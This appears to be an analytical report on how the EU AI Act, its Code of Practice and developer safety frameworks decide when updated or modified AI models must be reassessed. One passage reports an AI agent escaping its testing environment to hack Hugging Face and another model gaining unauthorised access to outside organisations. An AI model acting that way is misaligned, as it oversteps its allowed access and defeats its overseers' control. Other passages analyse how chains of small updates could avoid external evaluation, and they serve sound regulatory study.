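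If the developer averages Heron's weights with those of a sibling model that it trained separately, the merged model comes from two pre-training runs, and paragraph 23 doesn't determine which lifecycle it belongs to. This matters less because paragraph 121 adds the compute of both. Merging Heron with a sibling of 5 × 10^25 FLOP gives 1.52 × 10^26 FLOP, which is in the top class whichever lifecycle the merged model belongs to.

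The lifecycle rule doesn't cover a company that starts from someone else's model. Such a company takes on a provider's duties only if it changes the model enough, which the Commission usually judges by whether the change used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Once the company becomes a provider, its later updates presumably form a single lifecycle too, but the Commission doesn't specify when that lifecycle begins. For Composer 2.5, the start of Cursor's own training would be a more sensible date than the start of the large pre-training run, because Moonshot did that run and Cursor could hardly have assessed risks during it.

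### Assessment before release

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) turns the general duty of continuous assessment into specific steps. A signatory first writes a framework describing how it will manage systemic risk. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market.

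The framework must list and justify "trigger points" at which the company will run lighter evaluations. The company can define these by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses when it runs) or affordances (what the model can act on, such as tools). Heron's developer might run automated tests every four weeks, at the end of pre-training, and before giving employees access. It could also choose far fewer trigger points, because the Code gives no figures. The lighter evaluations don't have to meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation, but a worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment.

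A full assessment is due before the company places the model on the market. It has four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks. Every signatory must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
2. Analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity.
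3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria set out in the framework. For the four compulsory risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model hasn't reached.
4. If the risks aren't acceptable, add safeguards and repeat the process.

The company must normally bring in independent external evaluators as well as its own testers. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A company can limit the work by reusing any part of the model's earlier assessments that is still appropriate.

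The third step must include a safety margin, partly to allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment". A larger margin lets the assessment cover more later updates. If Heron scores 40 on a hacking test and the next tier starts at 60, the provider might still be able to rely on its original reasoning after an update that raises the score to 45. That would be much harder to defend if the next tier started at 46.

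The company sends the results in a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. In the report, the company must explain why the risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can allow a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if the company sends an interim report.

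### Updates after release

Measure 7.6 of the Code is the main rule for later versions. A company must repeat the full assessment and update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its explanation of why the risks are acceptable. Samwald and colleagues give five examples:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, or will do so, for instance through more post-training, new tools or more inference compute.
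- The way people use the model, or the systems that include it, have changed materially.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence or better testing methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

This covers changes that SB 53 might not, such as giving Heron 1.1 a command line and more time to reason. If these changes materially increase what Heron 1.1 can do, the developer must finish the new assessment and report before offering them on the EU market. If something other than a deliberate change makes an update necessary, such as users finding a much better way to prompt the model, the developer only has to act within "a reasonable amount of time".

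The word "materially" is the weak point, because it has no numerical threshold and the company is the first to apply it. A company with a large safety margin could also argue that an update made Heron materially more capable without undermining the explanation in its report. The second example suggests that this argument fails, because it gives a material change in capabilities as a ground for updating the report. The AI Office could reasonably insist on that reading.

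A separate six-month rule catches gradual change. If a model is among a company's most capable models on the market, the company must repeat the full assessment and send an updated report at least every six months. There are three exceptions, which OpenAI has written into its own framework:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report or update.
- The company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
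- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the company has identified.

If the developer improves Heron slightly every week, after six months it has to compare the current model with the one in its last report. SB 53 doesn't specify which version to compare against. The first exception doesn't apply if capabilities have changed at all, because it doesn't include the word "materially". The second exception is less clear, because the Code doesn't specify what the company must do if it postpones the more capable model. Presumably the delayed report then becomes due.

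### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 of the Code relaxes some requirements for a model that is no more dangerous than one a company has already assessed. The comparison is between individual versions, so a company can presumably compare Heron 1.1 with Heron even though the Commission treats them as one model.

The comparison needs a "safe reference model". According to the chapter reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, this can be a model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, even if it never had a full assessment under the Code. Otherwise, the model must have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have the report on that assessment. The company must also know the reference model well. Under the Code, a company is presumed to know its own models well enough, but for a competitor's model it needs all the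 information required for a full assessment, including the weights. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The company then has to establish three things about the other version, separately for each risk:

1. It doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the version could cause this kind of harm.
2. The version scores no higher than the reference model on up-to-date, quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The company can ignore minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
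3. It knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The company must allow a wide enough margin for measurement error and missing information. A version that qualifies for biological risks but not for cyberattacks would still need external testing for cyberattacks.

A version that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluations before release, and the company doesn't have to give outside researchers the free access that the Code otherwise requires after release. If the version qualifies for every identified risk, the company also doesn't have to make the six-month update or publish a summary of its Model Report. The company must still do its own full assessment before placing a new model on the market, and a material change can still trigger another.

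Without some exemption, companies would have to repeat a lot of testing and would learn little from it. If a company released an update every two weeks and each needed a four-week external evaluation, two evaluations would always be running at once. Outside evaluators are also scarce, and it makes more sense for them to study a new frontier model than a smaller related model that performs worse on every relevant test. The Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that external evaluation was still developing and that methods might be inconsistent at first.

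The case against this approach is that results on quick benchmarks determine whether a version gets more careful tests, but a dangerous new ability may show up only in the careful ones. Benchmarks can also be too easy. If Heron and Heron 1.1 both score 98%, the scores don't show which is better at harder tasks. On small tests, a real improvement can be hard to tell from chance, as with the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The Code's requirements for up-to-date benchmarks and a safety margin help, but the company still decides what counts as minor, and the exemption then removes the outsiders who might have disagreed.

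A series of small updates could make this worse. Suppose Heron scores 50 on a hacking test, each update adds 2 points, and the developer considers 2 points minor. If Heron remains the reference model, the gap grows to 4, then 6, and soon the developer can't plausibly call it minor. But if each update becomes the reference for the next one, the gap is always 2. After ten updates the score is 70, and the developer could have reached it without an outside evaluator testing any of the updates.

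The Code makes the second approach difficult but doesn't expressly forbid it. A new reference model must have completed the full assessment, so the developer can't use an update approved on quick benchmarks alone as a reference model. However, the Code doesn't specify whether an assessment that left out external evaluators under the exemption counts as complete. The Code states that it should be interpreted according to its purpose, which suggests that such an assessment doesn't count. It would be better to require that external evaluators have tested the reference model. This would still let smaller siblings use the exemption, but would prevent a long chain of successors from doing so.

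If a reference model loses its safe status, for example because of new evidence about its risks, the company has six months to find another reference model or meet all the requirements the exemption had excused it from. Appendix 2 does not require the company to withdraw the version that relied on the old reference during that time.

### Signatories and enforcement

Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. AI for Less Suffering, quoting the Commission's list, also names Cohere, IBM and Microsoft, and notes that xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter. The experts who led the drafting assumed that this chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, so the companies named here probably include a good share of them.

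The Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code and may reduce their fines for doing so, although following it doesn't conclusively prove that they comply with the Act. A company that hasn't signed must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act's requirements, for example by comparing them point by point with the Code. It can also expect more requests for information and access to its models, including detailed questions about modifications throughout the lifecycle. A company that hasn't signed must therefore still assess updates, but it could propose and defend different triggers for those assessments.

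During the first year, the Commission couldn't formally enforce these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office would presume that signatories were acting in good faith if they hadn't yet implemented everything. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a provider to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and can use its formal powers if those aren't enough, according to its question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

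The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission asked about protection against model theft, access for external evaluators, what companies did with the evaluators' recommendations, and monitoring after release. The last three topics are relevant to how companies assess later versions. In the reported questions, the Commission did not directly ask whether a company should have reassessed a particular update.

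Later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became public in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links them to two incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. If either incident involved an unreleased version, the case could test how much the Commission can demand before a model reaches the market.

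*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson had already raised the possibility of recalls in September. The Commission declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU. A recall would have to specify which versions it covered, because under the lifecycle rule "the model" could mean one faulty update or everything the provider had built from the same pre-training run.

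### The Digital Omnibus and possible revisions

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package intended to simplify the rules. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July. It mainly delays requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used as safety components in products. It doesn't suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

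The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. When Heron's developer connects Heron 1.1 to a command line in its own product, the AI Office therefore oversees both the model and the product. With one regulator responsible for both, a system update is less likely to escape oversight.

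The lifecycle rule comes from the Commission's guidelines, which the Commission can amend or withdraw without new legislation. In May 2026, the guidelines' download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still listed only the July 2025 version. The Code is also temporary, because the Commission expects formal technical standards to replace it eventually. Meeting those standards will give a company a legal presumption of compliance, which the Code doesn't provide.

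## The EU AI Act: when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

The EU's lifecycle rule applies only to changes that the provider makes or commissions, so it doesn't cover a version of Heron that a legal software firm has fine-tuned. The firm is a downstream modifier. Depending on how much it changed Heron, it may have become the provider of a new model, or it may have no duties under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

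### The one-third rule

Recital 97 of the Act states that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Act doesn't specify how much modification that takes. Recital 109 adds that when someone fine-tunes a model, the provider's duties should extend only to the fine-tuning. It's unclear which provider this means. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, consider two readings. Either only the original provider has these limited duties, or anyone who fine-tunes a model may become a provider. They find the second reading much stronger, partly because the original provider often won't know about the fine-tuning. Also, if modifiers could never become providers, an organisation could train a systemic-risk model on hate speech and release it without anyone having to assess the result.

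The European Commission also takes the second reading, but under paragraph 62 of its guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes how general the model is, what it can do, or how much systemic risk it poses. Under paragraph 63, a sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model did.

The Commission chose a fraction because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. For a dense model, a third of the compute means roughly a third as much training data, whatever the model's size. The released Heron used 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, so a modifier would have to use more than 3.4 × 10^25 to become its provider, enough for about 11 trillion tokens of ordinary training. The legal software firm used 10 billion tokens and 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of that threshold. The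 Commission doesn't explain why it chose a third instead of, say, a tenth.

The rule also depends on who made the change. If the firm downloads Heron's weights and trains them itself, the firm is clearly the modifier. But many developers keep the weights and let customers submit fine-tuning data through an online interface. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases. Heron's developer might then count as having made the change, which would make the legal version part of Heron's own lifecycle.

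### How strict the line is

The Commission calls the one-third figure an "indicative criterion". This is weaker than the Act's 10^25 threshold, which creates a legal presumption that a provider must rebut. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the one-third figure as a rule of thumb, and the test in paragraph 62 is still whether the change is significant. A company could therefore become a provider with much less compute if its fine-tuning gave a model a dangerous new ability. Conversely, a company that used 40% of the original compute to teach a model three more languages could argue that the change was not significant.

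The European Commission's FAQ describes the threshold more strictly: modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. If the Commission ever pursued a company below the threshold, the company could reasonably cite this wording. But neither document is binding, and the Commission also states that it will always need to look at individual cases. CMS advises companies below the threshold to record why their changes aren't significant.

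A company that exceeds the compute threshold becomes the modified model's provider only if that model is still general-purpose. Cursor's own training used 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, which is 5.7 times the compute used for the base model, Kimi K2.5, and 17 times the threshold. But Composer is built for coding, so Cursor could argue that it is not general-purpose. According to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission's consultation draft gave models that can only code as examples of models too narrow to count as general-purpose. They objected that code runs everything from trading systems to medical devices. The final guidelines leave coding out of their list of narrow models and treat code as a kind of text, so Cursor's argument would be harder to make now.

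### Counting a modifier's compute

The guidelines define the training compute of a model without systemic risk as only the operations that directly contribute to updating the weights. For a model with systemic risk, they define it as the cumulative total, including operations used to generate private training data.

Counting the compute used to generate training data can put a modifier over the threshold. Suppose the original model has systemic risk and used 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is 2 × 10^25. A modifier uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private training data and 1.5 × 10^25 to train on it. The total of 2.3 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the training alone isn't. Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem for models without systemic risk, because it's debatable whether generating a rollout contributes "directly" to an update.

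Estimates can also be off by up to 30%. If a provider reports 6 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from 4.2 × 10^25 to 7.8 × 10^25. The modifier's true threshold, one third of that figure, would then be between 1.4 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^25. The Commission expects companies to document their methods and assumptions, and a modifier with a careful estimate is presumably safe even if the estimate is somewhat wrong.

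Merging is harder to fit into the rule. Averaging two models' weights takes almost no compute, but the Commission includes the compute used to train both models in the merged model's cumulative total. If the same method applies to the modification itself, a person who merges Heron with someone else's 5 × 10^25 FLOP model on a home computer would be treated as having used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and would exceed the threshold for becoming a provider. The Commission probably didn't intend this. A hobbyist may also be exempt because the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", although the supply can be free of charge.

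Adding tools, changing the instructions or connecting the model to a database uses no training compute, so these changes don't count toward the one-third criterion.

### When the original compute is unknown

Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the original model's figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

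| Original model | Line if its compute is known | Line if its compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Heron, 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Systemic-risk model, 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Model without systemic risk, 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Model designated as having systemic risk, 5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

A company that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model usually faces a lower threshold for becoming a provider. For example, a company that adds 10^25 FLOP to the 6 × 10^25 model becomes a provider if it doesn't know the original figure, but not if it does. The difference is largest for models just below the systemic-risk threshold, where not knowing lowers the provider threshold by a factor of about 90. The last row is an exception because the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk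 based on its capabilities or impact, even if its compute is below 10^25 FLOP. For such a model, the standard threshold may be higher than the one based on its actual compute.

This gives most modifiers a reason to estimate the original model's compute or ask its provider for the figure. For an open-weight model, they can count the parameters, and if the developer has disclosed the number of training tokens, multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six may be enough. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a guest post by compliance professionals, warns that downstream companies may find compute hard to measure without information from the original provider. The Act doesn't penalise the provider for withholding the figure from modifiers, who bear the consequences.

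### Several modifiers in a row

Suppose three companies modify the 6 × 10^25 FLOP model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Each company is below the 2 × 10^25 threshold, so none becomes a provider under the compute criterion. The result is the same if each company's compute is compared with that of the model it received, because the second and third companies' shares fall to 23% and 19%. Yet the final model has used 1.14 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly half of it from the modifiers.

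The answer changes if each company adds 30% of the total so far:

| Company | Compute in the model it received | Compute it adds | Share of the first model's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First modifier | 6 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 30% |
| Second modifier | 7.8 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 39% |
| Third modifier | 1.01 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 51% |

If "the original model" means whatever model a company started from, each modifier's share stays at 30%, and the chain could continue indefinitely without anyone becoming a provider. But the guidelines also refer to "the provider of the original model", and the first modifier never became a provider. This suggests that the second modifier should compare its compute with that of the 6 × 10^25 FLOP model, which would put its share at 39% and make it a provider. The third modifier would then be starting from a new provider's model, which has used 1.01 ×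 10^26 FLOP in total, so its share would be 30%. On this reading, only the second modifier becomes a provider.

If none of the three could find out or estimate the original model's training compute, all of them would become providers, because each adds more than five times the default threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

One company could also make all three changes itself. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Commission doesn't specify whether a modifier's changes add up over time, but companies should track them in case they do. Adding them up seems right, because otherwise a company could avoid the rule by dividing one training run into three. It's harder to justify making the last of three unrelated companies responsible for changes that it didn't make and may not know about. The Commission could still find that company's change significant under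 paragraph 62, but it would have to decide which earlier model to use for comparison.

A chain of only two companies can also take a model into the systemic-risk class without creating a new provider. If the original model used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2.5 × 10^24, the modifier has used only 31% of the original compute, but the total is 1.05 × 10^25. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning compute likely counts towards the Act's 10^25 threshold, so the modified model should be presumed to have systemic risk. According to Hacker and Holweg, the consultation draft would also have made a modifier a provider if its compute took the combined total past 10^25 for the first time. They approved of this test because it stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting development between them, but the final guidelines omit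 it.

The one-third rule does resolve the case that California's SB 53 leaves unclear, in which company B adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training to a model that company A trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. B has added 37.5% of the original compute, so it becomes a provider in the EU.

### What a new provider must do

A modifier that becomes the provider of a model without systemic risk has fairly light duties. It must document the modification, but not the original training, for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It also needs a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of training content, both limited to the data it used for the modification. If it's based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative in the EU.

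If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must notify the Commission once it knows that it will cross the one-third threshold, and it then has all the systemic-risk duties. It must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft. The Commission limits the modifier's documentation, copyright and training-data duties to the modification, but doesn't repeat that limit for the systemic-risk duties. The limit would be hard to apply to them anyway, because a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, for example, comes from both its original training and the modification.

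A modified model can also be in the systemic-risk class when its base model wasn't. A new provider that starts from existing weights must include the compute used to train them in its cumulative total. If Kimi K2.5 took more than 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the total for Composer 2.5 would exceed 10^25 FLOP. Cursor could argue to the Commission, as any provider can, that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it couldn't rely on safeguards, because the Commission doesn't accept them as a reason to take a model out of the class.

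Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, and Endal and colleagues find it unclear what this means for a company that modifies such a model before then. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) considers the guidelines' answers on modified older models only partial. The simplest reading is that a company whose changes make it a provider has put a new model on the market and must comply at once. It could then have to assess risks before the original provider has to.

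### What the original provider still owes

When someone modifies a model and becomes the provider of the modified version, the original provider keeps its duties for the original model. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that both companies may have to comply.

If a modification falls below the threshold, it's less clear who is responsible for the modified version. Orrick says neither the Act nor the guidelines address this, and infers that the original provider remains responsible even though it didn't make the change. The Commission's reasoning in paragraph 65 supports that inference. Those who make large modifications become responsible for systemic risk because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how those modifications will change the risk. That implies that the original provider can foresee the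 effects of at least some smaller modifications and should allow for them in its own assessment.

Heron's developer should therefore expect people to remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on hacking data and give it a command line. The developer can try these changes before release, without knowing who will make them, and measure their effects. It doesn't follow that the developer must assess the legal software firm's version or every other fine-tune on the internet, because it can't test a version it has never seen.

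The Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they did, so the provider also has difficulty finding out. Orrick recommends that providers require this in their contracts. A licence could require customers to report any fine-tuning promptly, let the provider audit them, restrict certain modifications, and make the customer pay if its breach leads to a fine. This could work for a few hundred business customers, but not for people who download the model anonymously.

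Orrick suggests that a company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a modified model, even if the modification is below the line. Hacker and Holweg would go further and include a company that brands an unmodified model as its own. In their example, an imaginary "Prompt Company" that offers its staff "PromptCompany-GPT" would be a provider, but could avoid this by calling the model "UnicornGPT". CMS disagrees. In its view, a company that puts a lightly fine-tuned model in its own branded chatbot is only the provider of an AI system and has no extra duties for the model. CMS's reading fits the Act better, because a provider must have developed the model or had it developed, as well as market it under its own name, and renaming a model isn't developing it.

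### Open weights and models kept out of the EU

A modifier that becomes a provider doesn't have to prepare technical documentation or appoint an EU representative if it releases its version under a free and open-source licence and the model doesn't have systemic risk. To qualify, it must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and it can't charge for access. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

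The original provider of a smaller open model could keep track of later versions more easily by restricting what people may do with the model. But a licence that restricts modification too much is no longer free and open-source, and the provider then loses its exemptions. The Commission does allow proportionate safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Heron's developer has no exemption to lose, because its model has systemic risk, but a licence won't stop someone who has already downloaded the weights and is willing to violate the licence terms.

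Who counts as the provider can also depend on whether the original developer has excluded the EU. Suppose Heron's developer supplies the model only outside the EU, and the legal software firm builds it into a product that it sells in Paris. The Commission then considers Heron to be on the EU market, with the original developer as its provider. But if the developer has excluded EU distribution and use "in a clear and unequivocal way", the legal software firm becomes Heron's provider.

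The amount of compute the firm added doesn't matter. Even if it changed none of the weights, it would become the provider of a systemic-risk model that it didn't train and probably can't document. Without this rule, a model could reach EU customers through a product and nobody would have a provider's duties. A small company should therefore check the geographical terms of a licence before it considers the one-third rule.

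### High-risk AI systems

The Act has a separate rule for "substantial modifications" to high-risk AI systems. "High-risk" here describes a system's use, for example in screening job applicants or as part of a medical device, not dangerous capabilities. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, explains that a modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Whoever makes the change becomes the provider, and the system needs a new assessment. For example, a retailer might become a provider by using software approved for ranking job applicants to decide promotions. No compute threshold applies, and a change that involves no training can qualify. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on this rule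 in June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for safety components in products.

### The debate over the one-third line

The Commission acknowledged in July 2025 that few modifications might then meet its criterion, which it called "primarily forward-looking". It expects the number to rise as companies use more compute to modify models, and Composer 2.5 suggests that this has begun. In its FAQ, the Commission defends the high threshold as a way to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. This defence is reasonable for documentation, since regulators would gain little from thousands of reports on customer-service fine-tunes.

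The case for a compute threshold is less convincing for systemic risk, because a small amount of training can make a model much more dangerous. Hacker and Holweg cite research in which minimal fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour in unexpected and harmful ways. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) argues that compute thresholds miss modifications that use little compute, such as removing safeguards, and that a company can stop training just below the threshold. It finds much the same problems with thresholds based on the amount of fine-tuning data. A threshold based on the modifier's size would be easy to measure but a poor guide to risk.

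Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a short, structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the review found major risks. Connecting a model to ordinary company files would normally pass the review, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's records probably wouldn't. They would also have the original provider test the base model in general conditions and the modifier test its own version in the setting where people will use it.

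This would catch some dangerous changes that the compute criterion misses, and an honest company could do the review in much less time than a full evaluation. But the modifier would be judging its own change and would have a strong reason to find no major risks, since finding one would give it a provider's duties. Companies without safety expertise could also miss a risk. And someone who strips the safeguards from Heron to misuse it won't carry out a review first, so the original developer would still have to test for this kind of misuse before releasing the weights.

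## Developer safety frameworks: which new versions are assessed

Anthropic and OpenAI are among the dozen or so companies that publish safety frameworks. Each has two, one to meet legal requirements such as SB 53's and one that is voluntary. Anthropic's voluntary framework used to require a new assessment after a fixed increase in compute or a fixed number of months. Both companies now rely mostly on their own judgement of whether a version is much more capable or dangerous than earlier ones, with a review every few months as a backstop.

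Anthropic's voluntary framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy that law. OpenAI has a voluntary Preparedness Framework and a legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which serves as both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU's code of practice.

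SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking the framework it published under that law, so Anthropic would probably not violate SB 53 by missing a deadline that appears only in the RSP.

### Anthropic's numerical triggers

The first version of the RSP set a three-month interval between rounds of evaluations. In October 2024, version 2.0 instead required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or after six months of accumulated post-training enhancements, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The changelog lists no change to these figures in versions 2.1 and 2.2, so they seem to have applied until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

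Effective compute combines the amount of training compute with how efficiently the developer uses it. In Anthropic's example, tripling both the compute and the efficiency increases effective compute ninefold. The measure therefore accounts for better training methods, which a FLOP count alone does not.

If Heron's developer had followed this rule, a successor trained with twice Heron's 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, using methods twice as efficient, would reach the fourfold threshold and need a comprehensive assessment. Heron 1.1 would fall far short. Using another 3 trillion rollout tokens of reinforcement learning would add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 12%. With no gain in efficiency, the developer could make 25 updates of that size without reaching the compute threshold. The six-month limit would require an assessment much sooner, regardless of whether the developer considered any particular change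 important. It would also cover improvements that take little compute, such as better prompting or new tools, if "post-training enhancements" includes those, as it seems to.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic can keep that commitment only if it notices when a model has become that capable, so a model must not cross a threshold unnoticed between two assessments. The first version of the policy required a safety buffer to prevent this. The tests were meant to leave room for a sixfold scale-up before a model became dangerous, more than the fourfold interval between assessments.

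Anthropic couldn't establish that buffer. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists the ways in which it fell short during the first year:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first.
- Some evaluations left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts.
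- In one area of risk, it hadn't designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques couldn't support confident predictions, so it relied on observation and rough estimates.

The company judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to run evaluations often rather than make them more thorough. The three-day delay had given teams time to improve the tests.

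This argument is reasonable because a rushed evaluation can understate what a model can do. But doubling the interval allowed twice as much post-training between assessments, just as Anthropic gave up the fixed buffer. Version 2.0 called only for "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would affect a model's results. The policy still had a precise schedule, but whether it was frequent enough was now a matter of judgement.

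### How the numbers disappeared

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a capability threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic had already adopted an extra trigger because of this. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. "Clearly" left room for judgement, but because the comparison was always with Opus 4.5, a long series of small improvements would eventually require a report, even if no single step looked important. Anthropic published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026.

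Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the RSP replaced the old system. It introduced Risk Reports, which assess the danger from Anthropic's models together and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The current rules include neither the fourfold trigger nor the six months of post-training.

### Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its safety framework, in effect since 8 July, as current. That version requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all models publicly deployed on its "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. It must also cover some models used only inside the company.

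The scope has no compute threshold. If Anthropic had built the distilled model Heron Mini, the company would have to cover it, even though the model falls below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. A checkpoint that is stored but never deployed is outside the scope, which excludes many models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions" that it doesn't intend to release.

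Anthropic's policy allows it to analyse similar models together in a Risk Report if it justifies the grouping. For example, the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows that the chapter on misaligned models concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and has a section of about a page on all the others.

Grouping makes sense for risks that depend mainly on capability. If the strongest model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, a weaker model with the same safeguards probably can't either. Grouping is less convincing for misalignment, because a weaker model trained differently could have developed different tendencies. The justification for a grouping should therefore cover how Anthropic trained the models as well as how they score on evaluations.

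A Risk Report can leave out models released after its coverage date. In the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi gives the August report's coverage date as 15 July and objects that a month now seems like a long time, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier. Axios covered the report's publication on 14 August, so Anthropic used the full 30 days. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* notes that Opus 5 missed the cut-off. If the next report takes the full six months, a model released on 16 July could wait seven months, until mid-February 2027, for a Risk Report that covers it.

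### Off-cycle analyses

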